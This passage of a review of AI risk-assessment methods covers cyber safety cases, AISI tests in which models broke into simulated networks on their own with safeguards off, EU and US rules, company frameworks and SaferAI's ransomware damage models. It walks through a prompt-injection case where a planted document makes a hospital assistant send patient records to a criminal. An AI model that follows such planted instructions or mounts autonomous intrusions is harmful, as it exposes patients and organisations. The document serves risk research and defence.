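|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
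| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 86% of the Easy challenges but did slightly better on the Hard ones. The three-point gap could be chance, and averages don't show that a model failed one task and then passed a harder version of it. The zeros in the last column fit the premise, but below that level the difficulty grades were a poor guide to what the older model could do.

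The second premise requires the assessor to know only the easy attacks, so the list can be incomplete. But the assessor could still miss an easy one. Payroll fraud with a cloned voice requires no hacking, so a model could fail every capture-the-flag exercise and still write a convincing script for the phone call. The template includes deceptive emails among its methods, but the branch that Goemans and colleagues work out in detail includes only tests for finding and exploiting flaws.

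A ranking by skill also misses harm that comes from volume. Suppose an experienced group could attack five hospitals a month on its own and fifty with a model's help. The group's members are no more skilled than before, and a test of whether beginners can reach an apprentice's level would not detect the increase in attacks. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for a framework that also counts larger and more frequent attacks.

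The AI Security Institute considered the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but said confidence in it should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold. If the threshold is 60% and a model scores 5%, the tests could be quite inaccurate without changing the verdict. If it scores 55%, a small error in the tests or the threshold would change the verdict.

### After Zero Energy

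The strongest models no longer fail the easy tests. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take humans 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

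That network was small and weakly defended. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder one, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The article lists reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

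The result also bears on scenario lists. The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as "threat-modelled" and "security design reviewed". People had therefore considered how an attacker might get in and had checked the design, but the models still found paths that nobody had intended. The setup error weakens this evidence, because some of the models' access came from that error rather than from an oversight in the design.

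An attack path that nobody planted may still use familiar techniques, so the result doesn't show that these models invent new kinds of attack. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that no release of a language model had led to novel cyberattacks and that future cases were speculative. OpenAI now includes novelty in its threshold for "Critical" capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

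Both Zero Energy and the second half of OpenAI's threshold count an attack as successful if it reaches a set goal by any route. Testers can therefore detect an attack that nobody listed, provided they chose the right goal. A short list of goals seems better than a separate test for each route, at least for models strong enough to attempt the whole attack.

Developers of weaker models can still use the inability argument, but a developer of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra cannot use it for conventional cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute had expected that more capable systems would need other arguments, such as that safeguards prevent misuse. It thought these arguments would still include some inability claims, for example that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

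An assessor should choose different scenarios when a safety case relies on safeguards rather than on the model's inability to do harm. In an inability case, it is natural to test the easiest attacks because they require the least capability from the model. A safeguards case has to include the most capable attackers who are likely to try, because a filter that stops beginners may not stop a skilled group. A list of easy scenarios was a sensible start for the models of 2024, but it is not suitable for a safeguards case.

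### Protections that do not depend on the list

For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence of three protections that don't require anyone to predict the attack. First, the developer monitors the model, the products built on it and the wider threat landscape, partly by exchanging information with governments and security groups. Second, the developer has a written procedure for revising the safety case if monitoring reveals a new risk. Third, it has an emergency protocol for taking the model offline quickly.

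One of the two weaknesses the template records is that harm may happen faster than monitoring can detect it. Suppose a new kind of attack hits one hospital a day and the developer needs ten days to notice it and withdraw the model. Ten hospitals are hit, and withdrawal protects the rest. But if the attack hits two hundred hospitals on the first night, withdrawal comes too late for all of them. The fastest Zero Energy run took just over five hours, so it would fit into one night, although a real network would have defenders.

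The other weakness is that a developer loses revenue and customers when it withdraws a popular model, so it has a strong incentive to wait for more evidence. Goemans and colleagues leave both problems open and say that a full safety case should explain how the developer will handle them. One partial remedy would be to fix the trigger for withdrawal in advance, or to give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the model.

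Developers cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download, because copies stay in circulation. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight and more comprehensive risk modelling. The case for a short list is therefore weakest where developers release models openly.

Another kind of protection sets limits on outcomes. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that every sector combines estimates of probability with firm guarantees against events it considers unacceptable. They want the same combination for advanced AI. An engineer protecting the hospital's drug pumps could estimate the probability that someone tampers with them, or could fit a mechanical stop that makes a lethal dose impossible. The stop would work whether the intruder came through an email, the scanner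 company or a route that nobody has described.

Someone still has to list the harms, since the stop does nothing to protect patient records from theft. But harms are easier to list than the routes to them, as Collman and colleagues accept, so a guarantee of this kind requires less foresight than a list of attacks. The larger difficulty is that such guarantees are rarely possible for AI models. Touzet and colleagues point out that a model's internal parts come from an opaque training process rather than being designed by hand, so nobody has a design to check. They call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until that succeeds, firm guarantees seem more realistic for the equipment around a model, such as pumps and backups, than for the model itself.

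### Four named risks and a duty to search

European rules combine a short list of risks with a wider search for others. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but gives little detail on how. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign.

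The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also compile a list of other possible risks under five broad headings (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), using information about incidents, near misses and similar models. The examples they must draw on include major accidents, public mental health and the concentration of power. An appendix adds a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources of risk, from a model's ability to deceive to its access to physical systems. Signatories then write scenarios for each risk they identify and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

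The developer decides which candidates from this search count as systemic. A candidate qualifies only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale, so a developer could reject every candidate it finds. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios but doesn't specify one. Its rules are stricter for the four named risks. Signatories must define measurable capability levels for those, but may use different criteria for other risks if such levels don't fit.

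Outsiders will find it hard to judge how thoroughly a developer has searched. The EU's AI Office receives the full report, including a description of the search, but CSET notes that the public gets only a summary, and only under limited conditions.

Other parts of the Code deal with risks that the search misses. Signatories must add a safety margin to allow for errors in their assessments, weak safeguards and later improvements in capabilities. This margin can partly serve as a leak term. If a regulator accepts a total yearly risk of 5% and the assessor expects a leak of 2% from unlisted scenarios, the listed risk has to stay below about 3.1%. The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin and gives no figure, so a developer that expects few surprises can choose a small one.

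The Code also turns the template's emergency measures into commitments. Signatories monitor their models after release and update their reports when a serious incident or near miss undermines the case for safety. They normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. If a risk becomes unacceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Developers still have a commercial incentive to delay, but the AI Office can compare what they do with what they promised.

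The named list may change more slowly. The experts who chaired the drafting asked the European Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates only in very rare cases. Developers can release several generations of models in two years. During that time, the duty to search is the only part of the Code that would add a new kind of risk to an assessment.

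### Severe harm in state law

The California and New York laws start from the size of the harm. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

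As signed, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in a crime such as murder or theft. A ransomware attack on hospitals therefore seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal group directs the model, however many patients die. The EU Code's cyber category does not require the model to act without human oversight.

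New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, has a similar structure. That version counts a harm as critical if it kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or costs at least $1 billion, and results from either a CBRN weapon or a model that commits a crime without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

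Some companies set their own levels. Stelling and colleagues quote figures from the frameworks of two developers, xAI and OpenAI.

| Source | People harmed | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| xAI | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion |
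| OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

An incident that killed 80 people and did little other damage would pass California's threshold and none of the others. One that killed 500 would pass every threshold except OpenAI's. A list can therefore be complete for one of these purposes but leave out scenarios that matter for another.

### What company frameworks publish

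Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four kinds of risk. Only Google DeepMind covered all four that the graders looked for: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

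Few companies explain what they leave out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for giving reasons. Cohere said it excluded radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models that act autonomously or copy themselves, because it considered the research on them immature. Collman and colleagues criticised similar reasoning in Anthropic's framework.

Published risk models were rare. Meta scored highest for risk modelling, with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. Meta's framework gives a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent. One describes an AI system that breaks into a fully patched corporate network and completes the attack without human help. The two Astra models have since done something close to this in simulation, so at least one scenario on a short list anticipated a real development. xAI lists five steps through which someone could use AI to make a biological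 or chemical weapon, and the graders considered this the best published example in the industry. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, so readers cannot tell how much of the total risk the chosen scenarios are supposed to cover.

The graders also checked whether companies had ways to extend their lists. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% for processes to discover new kinds of risk through open-ended testing. Scores were slightly higher for identifying new risks after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50% for having some process to do this, and nine companies scored 10% or less. Meta also has a procedure for adding new risks to its assessments, but it applies only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, and a model could do harm well before that.

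These results count against the hope that short lists will grow into comprehensive ones, but they have limits. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promise in their frameworks, and some companies may search for risks more widely than they say. The grades also cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The graders were not neutral about method either, since they worked at SaferAI, whose researchers wrote much of the literature in favour of detailed risk modelling and which helped G42 write the framework that came third.

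Companies could improve by adopting practices that others already use. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion for identifying risks would score 47%, compared with a median of 16%. It would still lack a process for discovering new kinds of risk before release, because none of the twelve companies has committed to one.

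## A worked study: nine cyberattack scenarios chosen from 560 combinations

The companies that Stelling and colleagues graded published no probabilities for their risk models. In December 2025 SaferAI, the group behind those grades, tried to show that such probabilities can be estimated. One paper sets out Murray and colleagues' general method. Its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimates how much economic damage each kind does in a year, and how that changes when the attackers use AI.

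### From 560 combinations to nine

The method describes a cyberattack by its attacker, technique and target, and takes each from an existing classification. The attackers are classified using a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, which sorts hacking operations into five levels, from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority work of the most capable states. The seven techniques, such as phishing and malware, come from a study of real attempts to use AI in attacks. The targets come from official US and British lists of critical sectors. Five levels and seven techniques make 35 pairs, so 560 combinations imply 16 sectors.

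The team reworked this grid before choosing from it. It merged the sectors into four groups, placing hospitals with banks as targets rich in money or data. It also found the seven techniques too narrow, since a technique such as phishing is only one step of an attack, so it worked out whole attacks with cybersecurity experts instead. The figure of 560 therefore reflects the scale of the problem more than the number of options the team weighed.

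Murray and colleagues then favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed implausible ones, such as hobbyists breaking into critical infrastructure. They kept an attack only if they expected AI to make more than a negligible difference to it, and they dropped near-duplicates. The method also involves adding a few novel elements to make the set more varied. Four cybersecurity experts reviewed the list several times.

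| Scenario | Attacker | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 Phishing | Lone amateur with up to $1,000 | Tricks a small firm into paying an invoice to the wrong account |
| OC2 Data Breach | One to three people with about $10,000 | Buys stolen passwords, copies private data and threatens to publish it |
| OC2 IAB (initial access broker) | One to three people with about $10,000 | Steals passwords by phishing and sells them to other criminals |
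| OC3 DoS (denial of service) | Crime group of about ten with up to $1 million | Floods a bank or retailer with traffic until its service fails |
| OC3 SME Ransomware | Crime group of about ten with about $1 million | Steals and encrypts the data of a small or medium-sized firm |
| OC3 LgE Ransomware | The same | Does the same to a large enterprise |
| OC4 Small Infrastructure | Leading state-level team | Cuts power from a regional electricity company |
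| OC4 Large Infrastructure | Leading state-level team | Cuts power from a company that serves several US states |
| OC5 Espionage | Top unit of a leading state | Steals weapon designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

The team paired the two ransomware scenarios and the two infrastructure scenarios to see whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

The table has no scenario for the fourth group of targets, transport and emergency services. Both ransomware groups get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, so neither scenario matches the hospital attack that began with a deceptive email. The password broker scenario comes closer, because the team adds a rough estimate of the damage when buyers use the stolen passwords for ransomware. The study also measures all harm in dollars, so it counts a postponed operation only by its financial cost.

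The rule about expected uplift saves work, but it makes the nine scenarios unrepresentative of cyberattacks in general. If AI raises the risk in most of them, that is weak evidence about the attacks the team left out because it expected AI not to raise their risk.

### Estimating one scenario without AI

The method has six steps: choose the scenarios, break each into quantities, estimate those quantities without AI, pick benchmarks, estimate how AI changes the quantities, and combine everything in a simulation. For each scenario,

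expected yearly damage = A × N × P × D,

where A is the number of attackers, N the attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and D the damage from each success.

One scenario is a ransomware attack on a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are "affiliates", who rent ransomware from a larger criminal operation and share the ransom with it. To estimate A, the team started with about 700 affiliates worldwide, a figure that was itself based on assumptions about eight operations. It estimated that roughly 200 of them had the right level of skill. It assumed that 40% of those attack firms of this size, which leaves 80, and that 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32. About 29% of break-ins start with a software flaw, so the final estimate is about 10 groups, with a range from 1 to 40.

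The team compared three calculations of N. The working time of a ten-person group would allow about 150 attempts a year. The calculation from past successes gave 350, and the one from the income needed to keep a group together gave 400. The team settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. The last two calculations are not fully independent evidence, because both use a success rate of about 10% from the model.

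The team estimated P using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do inside a network. They left out steps that an attacker could skip and steps that other estimates already covered.

| Step | Most likely chance of success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Get in through the flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
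| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather valuable data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control of the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the systems | 80% | 60–90% |
| Get the victim to pay | 30% | 15–50% |

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying the first nine gives a chance of about 6.4% that an attempt ends with stolen and encrypted data. Ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would succeed about 128 times, and about 38 victims would pay. Damage is the ransom plus the cost of recovery. If each successful attack did $1 million of damage (an invented figure), the scenario would do $128 million of damage a year.

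One expert reviewed each set of estimates made without AI. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three. For example, they had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, and he called 85% a little high and suggested 60%. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, who knew to look for errors. It also covered only wrong numbers, and a reviewer may find it harder to notice a missing step or scenario.

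### From benchmark scores to damage

The team looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither tests social engineering, although several of the scenarios depend on it.

Experts then estimated each quantity for a series of imaginary AI models. They were typically given a benchmark task and asked how likely a crime group would be to succeed at a given step of the attack if it had full access to a model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. For the small-firm scenario, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated ten quantities at five levels of task difficulty, giving a range and a written reason for each of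 the 50 estimates. The experts answered alone, discussed the results online and then answered again.

The experts raised points that a capability test would miss. Some thought AI would bring in few new ransomware groups, because the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is being accepted as one. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts agreed that a model able to solve only the easy tasks would hardly help an attacker get into a network, while one able to solve the hardest tasks would bring the chance of getting in close to 100%. Raising the chance of success at that step alone from 60% to 95% would raise the chance of a complete attack from about 6% to about 10%.

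The questions assume that a model that solves one task can also solve every easier one, but real models don't always do so. An OpenAI coding agent had the best BountyBench result available to the team, with five tasks solved. These came 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in the team's ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. To fit this result into the risk model, the team used a scoring rule that treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

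Finally, a simulation combines the estimates. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Using one expert per draw keeps a consistent pessimist's answers together. The simulation also gives a more sensible range than multiplying the extremes would. Multiplying the low ends for A and N gives 75 attempts a year worldwide and multiplying the high ends gives 20,000, but both quantities would have to be extreme at once to reach either figure.

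Murray and colleagues report that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills. They therefore used human experts only for the small-firm scenario. For the other eight, they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

### What the nine models showed

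The team compared three situations: attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical AI that solves essentially every task in both benchmarks. The best AI of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in the amateur's phishing scheme, where AI helps to research victims and write personalized emails. The hypothetical AI raised the estimates well above the 2025 level. The Zero Energy results suggest that the strongest models of late 2026 are closer to this hypothetical AI than to the best AI of October 2025.

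Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues say this is partly because the AI tools of 2025 might slow down or mislead skilled teams, and partly because of a fault in the estimates. The ranges without AI had long upper tails, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even where the experts expected little change.

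The increases had different causes in different scenarios. AI sometimes brought in more attackers, sometimes made attacks more likely to succeed and sometimes raised the damage, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The models did not clearly show that AI would lead ransomware groups to target larger firms, and the evidence on infrastructure was mixed. A short list that tests only one mechanism, such as help for beginners, would therefore miss much of the effect.

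The study's estimates are very uncertain. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of numbers and costs were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The other eight scenarios rely only on simulated experts, so the study may understate the risk in all of them. The human estimates also had problems. One expert's value for attackers with AI was a third of the value for attackers without it. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions and offers them mainly so that others can say which ones they dispute.

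### Limits the team acknowledges

The team set the leak terms to zero for simplicity, and accepts that it has not included every path to success within each scenario. A ransomware group that gets its money without completing one of the listed steps counts as a failure in the model. The nine estimates can therefore be too low, regardless of which scenarios are missing.

Murray and colleagues also say their selection leans towards attacks that have been common in the past. They had heard stranger possibilities from experts, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program. They think the bias may be justified over the next twelve months, because novel scenarios "likely represent a fairly small part of the risk universe". They offer no data for this, but the incidents of 2026 are a first chance to check it.

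The bias is hard to remove because the method starts from a world without AI. If nobody currently carries out a certain attack, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The team's example is amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Someone would have to invent the absolute numbers for such an attack. The calculation also cannot include an attack that nobody has conceived of.

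Assuming that quantities are independent can also understate risk. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 10 groups that succeed in 5% of attempts and another with 30 groups that succeed in 15%. Multiplying the averages, 20 groups and 10%, gives 2 successes if each group tries once. The true average is 2.5, because the future with more groups also has the higher success rate. Profitable attacks do attract criminals, and the team says it didn't model this link.

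The method also handles rare disasters poorly. The experts gave ranges for the average damage, not for how much damage varies from attack to attack. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $900 million, the average is about $10 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will answer $1 million. The team expects its method to underestimate total risk in such cases and recommends separate models for extreme events.

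Other simplifications push the estimates up. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Nobody knows whether these assumptions raise the estimates by more than the omissions lower them.

### The missing number in a threshold

Suppose the listed scenarios add up to $2 billion of expected damage a year, and a regulator allows $3 billion. The total then depends on coverage:

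total risk = listed risk ÷ coverage.

| Coverage | Total yearly damage | Verdict at a $3 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.5 billion | Pass |
| 50% | $4 billion | Fail |
| 20% | $10 billion | Fail |

The system passes only if coverage is at least two-thirds, and the study does not establish what the coverage is. More careful work on the nine scenarios would make the $2 billion figure more accurate but would not show whether coverage reaches two-thirds.

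Murray and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They propose that a regulator first work out how each modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents, and then scale down the limit accordingly. For instance, if the nine scenarios covered 40% of the risk, a total limit of $5 billion would become a limit of $2 billion for the nine. But they give no way to estimate that share.

The small-firm scenario suggests how low the figure could be. The team began with 700 affiliates and ended with 10. The team's source attributes about 29% of break-ins to software flaws, so about 71% start in some other way, such as with a stolen password. If those attacks did as much damage on average, the total for the same groups and firms would be about 3.4 times the modelled amount. The other scenarios make up for some unknown part of this difference. Murray and colleagues explain that they often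 had to narrow a scenario to make it precise enough to estimate, and that covering much more of the risk would take many more models.

### What 22 experts made of such estimates

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a 2026 workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so the doubts it records come partly from people who built the method.

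They conclude that many current methods may work as lower bounds, because the chosen scenarios may capture only a fraction of the total. Lower bounds are useful for finding the main pathways and comparing safeguards. They are less suitable for setting thresholds or assuring people that a system is safe, since both need an upper bound or a worst case. The workshop found no objective test of when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has good catalogues of attacks, and is harder still to achieve for loss of control, which has no historical record.

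Calling the SaferAI figures a lower bound slightly overstates the case, because some of the assumptions push them up. The figures are better suited to comparing defences. If better backups cut the modelled damage by half and a better mail filter cuts it by a tenth, an error in the number of attackers affects both results equally and leaves their order unchanged. The order can still be wrong if the list of scenarios is unbalanced. For example, the mail filter would look useless if every ransomware scenario began with a software flaw.

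Participants also doubted that more detail would help while data are so poor. Going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that might be linked from 10 to 45, so a modeller soon needs more estimates than the evidence can support. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several simpler models with different assumptions and comparing their results, as climate scientists do. It is reassuring if the models rank safeguards in the same order, even when their dollar figures differ. But this agreement would not show that the scenario list is complete, because models built on the same list all leave out the same scenarios.

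### A network in place of separate attacks

Earlier work led by Jackson proposed modelling the whole threat as a single Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. The SaferAI team also uses Bayesian networks, but each of its networks describes one attack and links each step only to the step before. Jackson's approach links conditions that influence one another, including defences, and estimates the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a preset limit. Crossing the limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

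For hospitals, the variables might include the attackers' skill, the AI's ability and the quality of the backups. The network could then show that a more capable AI matters less where backups are good, without a separate model for each route of attack, so it may depend less on a list of routes. But someone still has to choose the variables, and the experts who fill in the tables will probably be thinking of particular attacks.

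Jackson and colleagues describe several drawbacks. The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. The tables also grow quickly, from 8 probabilities for a variable with three yes-or-no causes to 1,024 for one with ten. Experts would have to supply most of these with little data, a weakness that also limits the SaferAI models.

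### Asking for the total directly

Critics of the step-by-step method think experts should review everything known about a new AI model and estimate directly how much damage it will do in a year. The experts can then allow for criminals rushing into a profitable kind of attack, companies spending more on defence, governments stepping in, or an entirely new type of attack. A formula with fixed quantities omits these, and any one of them could change the answer more than a better estimate of one step.

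SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that some older research on expert judgement found that people estimated better when they broke a problem into parts. With a broad question, two experts may give different answers because they are picturing different events. The breakdown also shows where the risk comes from, which a defender needs to know. But the researchers concede that multiplying the parts together may cancel any accuracy gained from the narrow questions.

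The critics have a good answer to the point about agreement. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine or what the model omits. By calculating the total with their own formula, the organisers impose one answer and hide this disagreement, which may matter most for a decision about a threshold.

Comparing the two kinds of estimate would give a rough figure for coverage. If experts put the total at $10 billion a year and the nine scenarios add up to $2 billion, the implied coverage is 20%. Everett and Dezfuli estimate their leak in much the same way. The figure would be no more accurate than the experts' total, and people who know the same familiar attacks may leave the same risks out of both estimates. SaferAI's researchers would like to use broad estimates to check their detailed ones, but so far they have lacked the time and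 the money to pay the experts.

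## Attempts at full coverage: structured searches and merged catalogues

Murray and colleagues cut 560 combinations down to nine scenarios but could not say how much of the total risk those nine represent. Other researchers try to survey the full range of harms before anyone selects scenarios. They either give assessors a procedure for searching a system part by part or merge existing lists of harms.

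### An index of hazards

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) turn probabilistic risk assessment, the engineering tradition behind event trees and fault trees, into a procedure for searching for risks from general-purpose AI. They argue that an assessor can study a few threats in depth or many threats roughly, but rarely both. Jackson and colleagues treat the right balance as an open question. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

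Assessors work through an index with four main headings. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is the information it has about risky subjects, such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the conditions that let it act, such as its tools and access rights. Impact domains are what it could harm: individuals, society and the natural world. The headings are divided into ten groups and about sixty narrower "aspects". Wisakanto and colleagues want the upper levels of the index to be comprehensive. The lowest levels contain only examples of hazards, and assessors have to add their own from incident databases, specialist catalogues and experts.

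For each aspect, the assessor does a "bottleneck analysis". She imagines that aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, keeps the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. She considers harm from competence, such as writing a convincing scam, and from incompetence, such as recommending the wrong drug dose. More thorough assessments add pairs of aspects, since detailed knowledge of hospital software is more dangerous in a system that also has administrator access.

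### One hazard from source to score

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate how a pathway works with an attacker who plants a document in an AI system's reference material. Suppose this happens to an AI assistant at the hospital.

| Element of the pathway | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant adds outside documents to its own reference material |
| Hazard near the source | A criminal submits a document that contains hidden instructions |
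| Intermediate step | The assistant stores the document |
| Propagation | A nurse asks a routine question, and the assistant retrieves the document and follows the instructions |
| Hazard near the harm | The assistant sends patient records to the criminal |
| Area of impact | Individuals' privacy and security |

The assessor can trace this pathway forward from the assistant's ability to add documents. She can also work backward from the harm, "a criminal has the patient records", to everything that could have caused it. The backward search leads to the planted document but also to stolen passwords and bribed employees, so it is a check on the forward search.

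Next she estimates the probability of each step. Using invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that someone submits such a document within a year, a 20% chance that the assistant then follows it, and a 30% chance that the records get out before anyone intervenes. The product is 3%. Test results can inform individual estimates. If testers bypassed a safety filter in 30% of attempts, she would treat that as partial evidence of how well the filter would work in the hospital.

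The method uses broad bands, so she records the 3% probability as the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. A leak that costs $50 million falls in the lowest of six severity bands, which runs from one death or $10 million of damage up to 20 deaths or $200 million. A standard table converts the two bands into a risk level of 4 on a scale from 0 to 9. The same planted document might instead corrupt the assistant's advice on drug doses and kill 25 patients. With a probability of 1 in 5,000, that outcome would score 3.

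Bands suit unprecedented events, where an expert may be able to judge only the order of magnitude. They also hide real differences. In the lowest severity band, probabilities of 3% and 60% both score 4, so a hospital that cut the risk from 60% to 3% would see no improvement in its score. The table also gives catastrophes more weight than they would get from multiplying probability by consequence, a method Kaplan and Garrick disliked. A 50% chance of 20 deaths and a 1-in-50-million chance of 500 million deaths both amount to ten expected deaths, but the first scores 5 and the second scores 6.

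The final report card shows the highest score in each group of aspects. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious scenario, but the card doesn't add risks up. If there were twenty independent scenarios like the leak, each with a probability of 3%, the chance of at least one happening would be about 46%, but the card would still show a 4. A separate output counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could notice the other nineteen. Neither output includes a figure for the risk from unlisted scenarios.

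### What to do with too many scenarios

Murray and colleagues complained that this method leaves assessors with a "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios. The number of possible scenarios is indeed large, since ten groups form 45 pairs, sixty aspects form 1,770, and each pair could produce several scenarios through competence or incompetence.

Wisakanto and colleagues agree that nobody can enumerate every way AI could cause harm, and they offer several ways to limit the work. Assessors use bottleneck analysis to focus on the point where an aspect becomes dangerous. They pursue the pathways that look most severe, and for combinations of three or more aspects they rely on known threats and their own ideas. They can also choose among eleven preset levels of thoroughness. At the lightest, they look at a limited selection of groups. At the level recommended for standard work, they score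 all ten groups, use the sixty aspects as prompts and examine pairs. At the deepest, they score every aspect and trace how harm spreads through society. Touzet and colleagues, who also favour broad risk modelling, likewise accept that AI's general-purpose nature makes exhaustive scenario building difficult. They suggest using minimal cut sets or bottleneck analysis to find the scenarios that contribute most to risk.

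These measures make the work manageable by bringing back selection. The assessor uses prominent threat models to help decide which pathways look most severe, so famous threats again have an advantage. She has no fixed rule for when to stop and only records why she thinks she has sampled enough. Still, she has to look at headings she would otherwise have skipped, and an outsider can read her reasons and object to them.

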